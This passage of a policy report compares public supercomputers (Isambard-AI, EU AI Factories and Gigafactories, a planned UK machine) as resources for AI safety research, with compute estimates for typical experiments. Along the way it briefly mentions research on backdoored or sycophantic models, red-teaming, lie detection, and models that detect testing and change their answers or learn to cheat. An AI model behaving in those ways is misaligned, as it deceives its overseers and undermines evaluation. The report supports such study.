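Such groups may exist, because the list of four is a minimum. It comes from five searches for papers that acknowledge Isambard-AI. None of the searches targeted interpretability, although that field is well suited to open-weight models on public computers. The list also leaves out unpublished work, ongoing projects and any research that used Isambard-AI without acknowledging it.

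### Two stories out of ten

The poisoning study and Geodesic's first study are the only two safety projects among the ten in the University of Bristol's showcase. The ten aren't a random sample, so they can't support an estimate of about 200 safety projects among the machine's first 1,000. Even in a random sample of ten, finding two safety projects would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

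Safety's share changes again when it is measured in GPU-hours instead of projects. Five of the other stories include figures, which total about 1.7 million GPU-hours, mostly for dementia research and British languages. Assuming all 60,000 of Geodesic's GPU-hours were on Isambard-AI, safety's share of the hours in those five stories and the two safety stories would be about 3% if the poisoning study used the machine only to fine-tune Llama, and 12% if it trained all 72 models there.

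The known safety work has used a small share of Isambard-AI's capacity. The three main studies used about 240,000 GPU-hours at the highest estimate, or 0.5% of what the machine can supply in a year. If AISI's reservation is as little as 1% of the machine, these studies would have used up to half of one year's reservation.

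## The EU's AI Factories

An AI Factory is a public supercomputer for AI that comes with data, training and technical support. The Council of the European Union (EU) created the scheme in June 2024 through its *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024). Each factory must give users a single place to ask for help, support them in training and testing models, and teach people to use the machine.

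The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) runs the scheme. It is a partnership of the European Commission, nearly 40 countries and three private members. By early 2026 it had selected 19 factories and 13 smaller partner sites called antennas. An antenna offers local support and remote access to a factory's supercomputer, so its country doesn't have to buy one. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts total investment in supercomputers and factories at around €10 billion for 2021 to 2027.

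According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), ten of the 19 factories were waiting for a new system in January 2026, and six were offering an older supercomputer in the meantime. The partnership had about 30,000 Nvidia and AMD GPUs in operation and expected 27,000 more of the type used in Isambard-AI. Most of the new GPUs are in JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, which has more than four times as many chips as Isambard-AI.

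### Who pays, and who gets the time

The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running each new AI supercomputer, and the host country or group of countries pays the rest. The EU gets a share of the machine's time equal to its share of the cost. EuroHPC JU allocates the EU's time through Europe-wide calls, and the countries allocate their own. A safety researcher in Spain may therefore have two ways to apply for time on the same machine.

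AI projects compete for only part of the EU's time. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allots up to 30% of it to industrial innovation and up to 25% to AI for science. MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, for example, has 4,480 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation:

4,480 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 39.2 million GPU-hours a year

The EU's half is at most 19.6 million hours. Industry can use up to 5.9 million of these and AI for science up to 4.9 million, which is about 60% of what the UK's 2026 open access call offered to all subjects. The science call also covers three other large machines: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MeluXina in Luxembourg.

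### The access modes

Companies and scientists apply through different routes, which EuroHPC JU calls access modes. The table shows the four for AI.

| Access mode | Intended users | Size | Length | Decision time | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies, start-ups and beginners from industry | Small | 1–3 months | 2 working days | Order of arrival, after basic checks |
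| Fast Lane | Small companies and start-ups that have used supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 4 working days | Order of arrival |
| Large Scale | Companies with bigger AI projects | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days | Panel of experts |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Universities, research institutes, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded projects | Fixed amounts | 6 months | 1 month after the deadline | Peer review, then order of arrival |

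Small companies and start-ups can use the three industrial modes for free, and other companies can pay for what they use, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. A start-up that tests AI agents for dangerous behaviour could get 50,000 GPU-hours within a week through EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. At late-2026 rental prices, that time would be worth about $156,000 on H100-class chips, or $49,000 on the older A100s in some of the machines. In the UK, the same company could get only 20,000 GPU-hours without entering a large competition.

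EuroHPC JU's FAQ limits the industrial modes to applicants from industry and lists academia, research institutes, public authorities and industry as eligible for the science call. University safety groups therefore have to use the science call. The FAQ doesn't list non-profits as a separate category, so an independent one would probably have to apply as a research institute.

The EU's location rules are looser than those of the American and British programmes. Researchers in more than 40 countries, including the UK, Switzerland and Israel but not the US, can apply for the EU's share of time on supercomputers that EuroHPC JU acquired before 2020. A British alignment group that fails to get time on Isambard-AI could therefore apply for LUMI.

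EuroHPC JU also keeps its older access modes, mainly for scientific simulation. According to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, two of them give larger projects 12 months of access, but a decision takes four months for Regular and six for Extreme Scale. EuroHPC users can also get free help adapting their code, which is useful to safety teams because LUMI's AMD chips can't run software written specifically for Nvidia's.

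### A pass mark for science projects

The science call had six deadlines in 2026. Expert reviewers judge each proposal on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. In the call's predecessor, the March 2024 call for AI and data-intensive projects, reviewers scored each criterion from 0 to 5 (EuroHPC JU, 2024). A proposal needed at least 3 on every criterion and 10 in total. Proposals that passed got computing time in order of arrival until the hours for that deadline ran out.

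Under those rules, a proposal with scores of 3, 3 and 4 passed, while one with 5, 5 and 2 failed. A proposal with a perfect 15 had no priority over one with 10 that arrived a day earlier. The current call has the same three criteria and order-of-arrival rule (EuroHPC JU, 2025), so the pass marks may well be the same.

This system suits safety research better than the UK's open access call, because a proposal only has to be good enough and submitted early enough. However, an excellent proposal submitted on the last day can lose to a mediocre one submitted earlier.

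Projects that already have EU research funding skip the evaluation and get priority, and other applicants share the remaining computer time. A safety group with a grant from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, can therefore get computer time quickly.

Safety research might still not fit the call. EuroHPC JU describes the science mode as meant for research that relies on AI models "as part of their research workflow". That covers a biologist who uses a model to predict protein shapes. A strict reviewer might question a study of whether language models deceive their users, because the model is the object of the research rather than a tool for it. But the call also names machine learning and large language models as areas of focus, so the study would be easier to justify here than under the UK's list of science priorities.

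An award from this call can be large enough for serious safety experiments. On a personal page titled *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, vantuan5644, a member of one winning team, reports receiving 60,000 node-hours on MeluXina over six months and values them at about $300,000. Each of MeluXina's GPU nodes (individual computers in the cluster) has four A100 chips, so the award comes to 240,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 76,000 on an H100. Counting GPU-hours alone, the H100 figure would cover the three full training runs in Geodesic's study of good and bad stories about AI, but only about a fifth of the 350,000 GPU-hours requested by the hypothetical group in the UK example.

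### What "trustworthy AI" means in the rules

The Council stated its aim in the title of the 2024 regulation as boosting "European leadership in trustworthy artificial intelligence". This directly affects applicants in one clause, which limits eligibility for the AI machines to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical AI models, systems and applications" in line with EU values. The Council defined "AI factory" and "AI-optimised supercomputer" in the regulation, but not "trustworthy".

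Trustworthiness is therefore an entry condition. A start-up that predicts crop disease and a lab that studies deceptive models must both meet it, and doing so gives neither an advantage. Trustworthiness isn't one of the three scoring criteria in the science call, although a reviewer could reward safety work under excellence or impact. The call lists "ethical" AI as a focus, but alongside generative AI and machine learning in general. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) has no competitive selection in which trustworthiness could earn points.

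A literal reading of the condition could cause trouble for safety researchers who build untrustworthy models on purpose. Souly and colleagues trained models with hidden backdoors, and Africa and Mani gave their models faults such as sycophancy. A sensible reviewer would consider the purpose of the experiment, but an applicant would be wise to explain it.

In another, more helpful clause, the Council wants the AI machines used primarily for the "development, testing, evaluation and validation" of large general-purpose models and new AI applications, and for AI work on scientific problems. Testing models for dangerous capabilities fits the first of these uses well. However, testing can also mean measuring how accurately a model translates Latvian, so the clause doesn't favour safety over other kinds of evaluation.

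Elsewhere, EuroHPC JU uses "trustworthy" mostly to mean lawful and under European control. In April 2026, it opened a call, with an indicative budget of €25 million, for work to coordinate the factories and "promote trustworthiness and compliance" (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The work consists of common service standards, secure data sharing and a supply of open web data. In its later tender for larger sites, it asks for "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI" and then sets conditions on privacy, data location and legal jurisdiction.

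Complying with the law involves some safety work, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. But a university lab can build a lawful model without learning anything about how to detect deception, the kind of research a safety subsidy would need to fund.

### Who has won time

EuroHPC JU awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects between the end of 2021 and January 2026. That period began more than three years before the AI Factory calls opened, and the total includes work in many other fields, such as climate and materials simulation. It isn't broken down by subject, so it doesn't show how many projects concerned safety. Counting them would require going through the individual awards, or the papers in which users must acknowledge EuroHPC's machines, as earlier sections did for a few American and British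 projects.

Two of the largest publicised awards went to developers of language models. Four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo in 2024 through the Large AI Grand Challenge, a European Commission competition. An even split would give each company 2 million GPU-hours, more than the largest award in the UK's open access call, though on slower chips. Portugal Global, the Portuguese trade agency, lists three of the winners as Unbabel and Tilde, which work on translation, and Textgain, a Belgian company that specialises in analysing hate speech.

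Textgain's hate speech analysis comes closest to safety research, but it doesn't count under the rule used for the American awards because it mainly concerns what people write. The same techniques might help filter a chatbot's answers.

The other award went to OpenEuroLLM, which builds open language models for European languages. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced an award of more than 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. It described itself as the first AI project to receive "strategic access" across several EuroHPC centres. The award is for building the models, though safety researchers could later study them because they will be open.

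### Time for regulators and evaluators

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Both it and independent organisations that test models could use computer time, but none of the access modes listed by EuroHPC JU and IT4Innovations is reserved for them. A public authority can apply through the science call, which gives six months of access, starting up to a month after the next deadline. That may be enough for developing test methods on open models, but the wait is too long for urgent tests before a release.

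The AI Office may have a separate arrangement with EuroHPC JU that isn't on the standard list of access modes, just as OpenEuroLLM's strategic access isn't. The OpenEuroLLM award also shows that EuroHPC JU can commit a very large amount of computing time on several machines to one public purpose. It could make a similar commitment to safety testing if its members wanted to.

### Better for research than for business

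Interface, a European technology policy think tank, published the most detailed outside analysis of the factories, *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025). It covers the 13 factories that EuroHPC JU had selected before October 2025. Interface concluded that they are well placed to support public research on medium-sized models, but aren't enough to boost commercial AI across the EU.

Interface based this mainly on who runs the factories and where they are. Eleven of the 13 had a university or research institute as a partner, while just over half had a partner from the private sector or one that supports private companies. Nine covered at least five industries, so Interface saw little specialisation despite the official lists of strategic sectors. Only two were in or near a major centre of AI talent (Paris and Barcelona).

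Interface was also concerned about the application rules. A company that finds customers faster than expected can rent more chips from a commercial cloud the same day, but at a factory it has to apply again, and no award lasts longer than 12 months. Interface expected companies to use the factories to build prototypes and fine-tune existing models, then move elsewhere. It recommended planning for that move and placing future sites where they would strengthen a promising local industry.

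These predictions are reasonable, but Interface did not examine records of who had received computing time or what companies did with it, and most of the factories were new. A factory run by universities could still attract many start-ups if computing time is free and available within four days.

These findings are mostly good news for safety research. A team studying deception in open-weight models needs experienced supercomputing staff and a few months on a medium-sized share of a machine, and doesn't need to serve millions of customers. Interface mentions that the factories are hoped to increase collaboration on trustworthy AI, but doesn't assess whether this is happening.

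### AI Gigafactories

The EU's next step is to build much larger sites called AI Gigafactories. In March 2026, EuroHPC JU described them as having more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), published in July, also allows a medium size with at least 75,000. EuroHPC JU plans to choose up to seven groups of companies and other organisations to build and run the sites.

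| | Medium size | Large size |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at first, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per project for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The Gigafactories will be mainly commercial. Each will cost an estimated €4–5 billion, and the EU's contribution can't exceed 17% of what the operator spends on computing equipment. National governments must at least match the EU's money. In return, the public funders receive computer time over five years. They don't own the machine, unlike at the AI Factories, where EuroHPC JU owns the new AI supercomputers.

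The tender therefore does set aside time for public use. EuroHPC JU doesn't give the number of hours because the price depends on the bids, but the budget allows a rough estimate. In the first phase, the EU and national governments will together spend at least €2 billion across the seven projects. At the H100 rental price of $3.11, or about €2.70 if a euro is worth $1.15:

€2 billion ÷ €2.70 ≈ 740 million GPU-hours, or about 148 million a year

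That is three times what Isambard-AI can supply, and about 8% of the seven sites' minimum initial capacity. The real figure could be higher, since EuroHPC JU expects large bulk discounts, or lower, since the price has to cover software and support as well as chips. If governments gave safety research 1% of this time, it would get about 1.5 million GPU-hours a year, slightly more than the largest award in the UK's 2026 call.

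EuroHPC JU divides the public time by type of service, with no share set aside for any research subject. At the medium sites, half will go to platforms on which users train and run their own models, and half to ready-made AI services. At the large sites, platforms will get 60% and ready-made services 40%. EuroHPC JU can shift the split by up to 10% in the first contract and change it in later contracts.

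Safety researchers would need the platforms for interpretability and training experiments. The ready-made services include models that the operator hosts, which researchers could query but probably couldn't examine the internals of. EuroHPC JU intends these services mainly for public administrations and small companies. The services also include "guardrails for safety and compliance" and tools for checking that a system follows the AI Act. A safety company might sell such tools to an operator, but the tender treats them as products for people who use AI.

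EuroHPC JU will choose the operators on technical quality, potential impact, financial feasibility, scale and value for money. Decisions about which researchers get the public computing time will come later, and national governments will make many of them. According to guidance EuroHPC JU wrote for governments before the tender, each country manages the capacity it buys. A national AI safety institute could therefore ask its own government for a share without waiting for an EU-wide rule.

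A clause on exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large foundation model, might also help large safety experiments. If the public buyers ask, the operator must use its best efforts to provide the chips in a single block and give the job priority. The clause guarantees neither, because commercial customers will be using the same machines.

Safety groups will have to wait for any of this. Each operator has up to 18 months after signing its contract to open the first phase. The expansion to 75,000 or 100,000 chips depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

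## Are the machines large enough for frontier-model experiments?

The public machines are large enough for most safety experiments on open-weight models, but far too small to reproduce the largest commercial training runs in a reasonable time. Their size hardly matters for tests of closed models, because those models run on the developer's own computers. The table uses Isambard-AI as the example and assumes 40% utilisation.

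| Experiment | Main limit | Compute needed | Does a public award cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a closed model through its developer's interface | Model access, including the cost of credits | Almost none on the public machine | Only with credits from elsewhere |
| Examining the internals of a trillion-parameter open-weight model | Memory | 44 GPU-hours to read a billion tokens | Yes |
| Training a small model from scratch | Total compute | 19,000 GPU-hours for 0.9 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens | Yes |
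| Further training of a trillion-parameter model | Memory | 13 GPU-hours for 100 million tokens, on at least 167 chips | Yes |
| Reproducing a training run of 10^26 FLOP | Total compute | 69 million GPU-hours | No |
| Running AI agents as researchers | Model access, then compute for their experiments | About 2,300 GPU-hours a year per agent, before any experiments | For tens or hundreds of agents |

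Chip networking isn't the main limit for any of these experiments on Isambard-AI. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues specified a high-bandwidth network that lets one chip read another's memory directly. But networking does make it hard to combine machines, because chips training one model together exchange corrections at every step. A team therefore can't easily combine computing time in Bristol and Cambridge for a single large run.

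### Testing closed models

A researcher can red-team a commercial model from a laptop, but needs the developer's permission and enough credits.

The cost depends on the test. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). These prices are a rough guide to those of closed models, because Moonshot didn't price K3 as a discount substitute for them. At these rates, a test with 100,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens, each with a 1,000-token reply, would cost $2,100.

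Tests of agents cost far more, because an agent rereads its growing record at every step. If one long attempt at a task reads 2 million tokens in total and writes 100,000, it costs $7.50, and 1,000 attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $750,000. Discounts for repeated input would lower the bill, but the tests could still use up much of the $1 million in credits that OpenAI gave the American pilot for safety research.

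Public chips can help with such a study by running a second, open-weight model that writes the attacks or grades the replies.

### Holding a trillion parameters in memory

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them on each token, according to All Things How's *Kimi K2.6*. All 1 trillion still have to be in memory, because the next token may use any of them, but the model does only about 3% of the arithmetic it would do if it used every parameter on each token.

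Moonshot distributes the weights at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. That makes 500 gigabytes, and each Isambard-AI chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory:

500 ÷ 96 ≈ 5.2, so at least 6 chips

The model needs 11 chips at 8 bits and 21 at 16 bits. These are minimums, because the text being processed also takes up memory and some of the model's layers may be stored at higher precision. Local AI Master's *Kimi K2.6* (2026) recommends eight H100s. Isambard-AI has four chips per node, so the natural choice there is two nodes, which have 768 gigabytes of memory in total.

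Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active on each token, and was the largest open-weight release as of July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, estimates that it needs about 1.56 terabytes of memory at 4-bit precision. Fitting it on Isambard-AI would take 17 chips, which in practice means five nodes.

Users in an online discussion, *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, disagree about the hardware K3 needs. One says the weights are already at 4 bits and need about 21 H100s, while another says they are at 16 bits. The 16-bit version would need at least 59 Isambard-AI chips. Thunder Compute's figure supports the first user.

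Once the model is loaded, examining it takes little computing. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training takes. Running a billion tokens through Kimi K2.6 therefore takes 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 44 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. Even at a tenth of that utilisation, the job would use less than 5% of a Gateway award, the smallest UK award.

Storing the results can be harder. The Kimi K2 models have 61 layers, and each passes on 7,168 numbers per token. Saving all of them at 16 bits takes almost 0.9 megabytes per token, so a billion tokens would fill about 870 terabytes. That is 4% of Isambard-AI's main storage system, which holds 20 pebibytes according to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues. A sensible team would save only one or two layers, at 14 terabytes each, or analyse the numbers as the model produces them.

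### Training small models from scratch

Here the limit is total compute. Small models fit easily in memory, but developers now train them on a great deal of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes one with 0.9 billion parameters that read 5.03 trillion tokens in its main training stage. By the rule of thumb, that is:

6 × (0.9 × 10^9) × (5.03 × 10^12) ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 19,000 GPU-hours

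This is nearly twice a Gateway award, and the resulting model is small enough to run on a phone. A safety experiment usually needs several versions that differ in one respect, and 20 of them would take about 380,000 GPU-hours. A team that doesn't need the best possible small model can train on less text. Geodesic trained its much larger models on about a ninth as much text. All the completed studies described earlier would fit within the largest UK award.

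That award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, provides about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a fairly large model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, from the South Korean government's programme for national AI models. Its developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so the planned run would take about 2 million H100-hours. The largest UK award would cover around 70% of that, and the whole of Isambard-AI could complete the run in about 15 days.

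A safety group could therefore train one large model or many small ones. Training many small ones is usually more informative, because the group can test whether differences between them are due to chance. But small models can't carry out long tasks with tools, so the group would learn little from them about how a capable agent would behave over several hours.

### Further training of a large model

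Ordinary training needs far more memory than running a model does. For each parameter, the chips typically hold the weight and its correction at 2 bytes each, plus 12 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide the corrections. A trillion parameters at 16 bytes each take up 16 terabytes:

16,000 gigabytes ÷ 96 ≈ 167 chips

The amount of computation is small by comparison. Fine-tuning Kimi K2.6 on 100 million tokens takes about 13 GPU-hours. If 167 chips ran efficiently, they would finish in under five minutes, which could be less time than it takes to load the model.

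Researchers can avoid most of the memory problem with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA needs a few dozen chips if the frozen weights are stored at 16 bits, and fewer at 4 bits. It is good enough for many experiments, such as training a fault into a model and then trying to detect it. It is less suitable for studying how full training changes a model, because it restricts what can change.

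Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, uses much more computing because the model must write out every attempt. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* cites about $294,000 for this stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is 147,000 GPU-hours, just under the maximum allowed under the UK's old Innovator route. A safety group with a large award could repeat such training on an open-weight model and see whether it learns to cheat.

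### Reproducing a frontier training run

At 40% utilisation, the whole of Isambard-AI delivers about 7 × 10^25 FLOP a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take:

10^26 ÷ (5,448 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 4.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 530 days

No other user could run anything during that time. The largest open award would supply 2% of the run.

The figure of 10^26 FLOP is a useful yardstick because Anthropic recently disclosed how its own models compare with it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a statement by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan made the statement in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article on how developers might slow down together. *backslashN's Shortform*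 (2026) also quotes the article as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less", and adds that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes post-training.

This puts some frontier models closer to the reach of public machines than outsiders had assumed. Training a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take Isambard-AI about 160 days. But the statement is limited to "most", and the commentator Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure Nesov uses for illustration, would take Isambard-AI over four years.

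The assumed utilisation is reasonable for the main stage of training. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on a training method, calls 40% typical for large models of this kind on H100s. Reinforcement learning uses the hardware much less efficiently, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume at most 20% utilisation for that stage. If utilisation averaged 25% over the whole run, training would take about 850 days instead of 530.

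Developers also need computing for experiments to work out how to do the final training run. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. By their estimate, the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over later periods. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

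If the same shares applied to a run that kept Isambard-AI busy for 530 days, the full research effort would take 6 to 15 years, while the machine is expected to stay in service for 5 to 6 years. A newcomer could skip some of this work by copying what others have published, although Denain and Wu found only inconclusive evidence that companies behind the frontier save compute this way.

Kaplan attributes Anthropic's low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, much of which the company keeps to itself, so a university with 10^26 FLOP and only published methods would probably end up with a weaker model. There is also a gap in spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by You. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of Isambard-AI's full £300 million cost in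 less than four days.

Few safety questions need a complete frontier training run. The best reason to attempt one would be to study how a trait such as deceptiveness develops during full-scale training, using every intermediate version of the model. A developer could make this research possible far more cheaply by saving and sharing intermediate versions of a model it was training anyway.

### Private weights and open substitutes

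More chips would not let British researchers run Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic has released, because the company keeps its weights private. Some models aren't available even through an interface. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2 on the company's combined measure of ability.

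A government could ask a developer to lend it a model, but would need somewhere secure to keep the model. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues planned Isambard-AI's defences with state-sponsored hackers and corporate espionage in mind, but a company might still hesitate to put its most valuable files on a machine with thousands of users. Researchers could instead work inside the developer's own systems, which would require the developer's cooperation but no public compute.

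Most outside researchers therefore rely on open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months for cyber. These comparisons involve released models, so open-weight models are further behind the models developers use internally.

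An open-weight model is a good substitute when the research is about a method or a mechanism. A team building a lie detector can make Kimi K2.6 lie, read its internal activity and measure how often the detector is right. If the detector fails on this model, it is unlikely to be ready for a stronger one. Open-weight models also help to estimate dangerous capabilities, since researchers can remove the safeguards and test what the model can do. If an open-weight model can break into a certain type of network, more capable closed models probably can too.

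The absence of a behaviour in an open-weight model is weak evidence that closed models lack it, because a closed model may be more capable or have gone through different training. If the strongest models detect that they are being tested and change their answers, a study of a model that doesn't detect this will miss the problem. Experiments on an open-weight model also can't test whether the filters and monitors around a commercial product work.

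The families aren't entirely separate. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Some of Claude's behaviours may therefore appear in open-weight models, but a researcher can't tell which without checking Claude itself.

### AI agents as researchers

AI agents can now do some research themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on a benchmark that tests whether they can reproduce published results, and that they had nearly solved it fifteen months later. It also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours.

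A safety group might use such agents to try hundreds of variations of a detection method. It would need chips for the experiments and a model to direct the work. If the best agent uses a closed model, that model runs on the developer's servers, so the group needs credits to use it as well as GPU-hours. The American pilot can offer both through one application, whereas AIRR's Gateway awards provide only time on the machines.

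With an open-weight model, everything can run on the public machine. Two nodes of Isambard-AI have 768 gigabytes of memory, of which Kimi K2.6 takes at least 500. The rest holds the agents' working records, which take roughly 7 gigabytes per 100,000 tokens. Perhaps 20 to 40 agents can therefore run at once, each needing about a quarter of a chip.

The largest UK award is equivalent to 160 chips for a year. If 16 of them ran two copies of the model for 60 agents, each agent would have 2.4 of the remaining 144 for experiments. That is plenty to fine-tune small models but not enough to train large ones. Running the agents takes much less compute than the experiments they could usefully do, so a larger team soon runs short of compute. It may also run short of people to check the results.

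### Queues, quotas and unfamiliar chips

A project can have enough hours and still struggle to use them, because a loaded model consumes hours even when idle. Keeping Kimi K2.6 loaded on eight chips would use up a three-month Gateway award in 52 days, and keeping Kimi K3 loaded on 20 chips would take 21 days. Researchers can load the model only when they need it, but then they have to wait in the queue each time.

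Large jobs are harder to schedule because all their chips must be free at the same time. Full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model needs 167 chips, about 3% of Isambard-AI. The scheduler may have to leave chips idle as other jobs finish, until enough are free. UKRI also limits how fast a project can use its hours.

Many awards last six months, which suits a planned set of training runs better than open-ended research. If the first result is surprising, the team may have to apply again before following it up.

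New models can also use number formats that a machine's chips don't fully support. Thunder Compute says that K3's 4-bit format runs at full speed only on newer Nvidia and AMD chips. An H100 can load the weights but has to convert them as it runs, so Isambard-AI can run K3, but not at the format's full speed. Researchers also have to adapt software for Arm processors in Bristol or AMD chips in Finland.

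Users' reports suggest that these problems are manageable. Most of those surveyed for the government's evaluation thought access was worth the effort. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports that the University College London team behind the project on British languages was queuing to use the machine before it officially opened.

Geodesic's long training runs used the chips fairly efficiently, but Africa and Mani's small fine-tuning jobs took far longer than the rule of thumb predicts. Applicants planning many short jobs could therefore estimate their needs better by timing a few before asking for hours. There is less evidence from people who gave up on the public machines. Salmon reports that almost half the users in a separate survey of demand used local or private clusters, but does not say whether they did so because of queues.

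### The UK's planned machine for inference and agents

The UK's next large AIRR machine is meant to run models and agents as well as train them. DSIT calls it a heterogeneous supercomputer because it will combine several types of chip. A "spine" of established hardware will handle general AI work, and separate modules will specialise in inference. Software will coordinate the parts, so that an agent's reasoning could run on one type of chip and its experiments on another. DSIT may add a quantum computing module later.

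| Part of the £750 million budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| New inference hardware, through an advance commitment to buy it | £150 million |
| More specialised hardware for the second phase | £250 million |
| Established hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure | £350 million |

The first phase is due in early 2028 and will need up to 10 megawatts of power. The full service should follow in the financial year 2029/30 and need 20 to 30 megawatts in total, compared with less than five for Isambard-AI. DSIT's invitation to possible hosts doesn't commit the department to funding any of them.

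The machine will still be smaller than those used for frontier training. At the price DSIT paid for Isambard-AI, the entire £750 million would buy about 20,000 chips of the same type, which would need almost five months for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips will provide more compute per pound, but only part of the budget is for specialised hardware. That part is more than half, and the rest has to cover other costs, including a building.

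The design suits automated safety research much better. Agents spend most of their time generating text, which inference chips should do more cheaply than general-purpose chips. They would also suit large evaluations. Having the spine in the same machine would let agents train small models and test them without moving data elsewhere.

New types of chip could also make this work harder. Manufacturers tune inference hardware to run standard models quickly, but interpretability researchers need to interrupt a model, copy its internal activity and change it. If the software for the new chips doesn't allow that, those researchers will have to share the spine with everyone else. DSIT could test for this by including an interpretability job in the trials it uses to choose hardware.

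Timing is a bigger concern. The first phase is due about 20 months after the mid-2026 announcement, which is longer than AI systems took to go from 20% to near-perfect scores on the benchmark for reproducing research. The amount of new AI computing capacity sold worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so quarterly sales would be more than four times as high by the time the machine opens. Public machines fall behind quickly in such a market. Salmon notes that in the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

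Models are also getting larger. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.6, which came out three months earlier. A module that DSIT chose in 2026 for that year's models might have too little memory for those of 2028. Buying in phases reduces this risk, because DSIT can choose the later hardware when it knows more, and it has said it will adapt the requirements. Better algorithms also help, since they let the same chips run more capable models each year.

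The security timetable could limit early use. Hosts may obtain the required certifications as late as December 2028, months after the first phase is due to open. A developer thinking of lending a private model for safety tests would probably wait until then.

Safety groups that want to use agents in 2027 will need capacity sooner. AIRR's cloud service could help, because rented capacity can adapt to new chips and models more quickly than a purpose-built machine. Approval would also have to be faster, since a team of agents can finish a round of experiments overnight, while even a Gateway application takes about a month.

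## Laws and proposals to reserve public compute for safety research

None of the three programmes guarantees computing time to safety researchers outside government. Legislators in California and the US Congress have tried to include AI safety in laws on public computing, but so far those researchers have received no computing time as a result.

### CalCompute: a purpose without a budget

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. Most of it regulates companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest of them must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. One section sets out plans for a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute.

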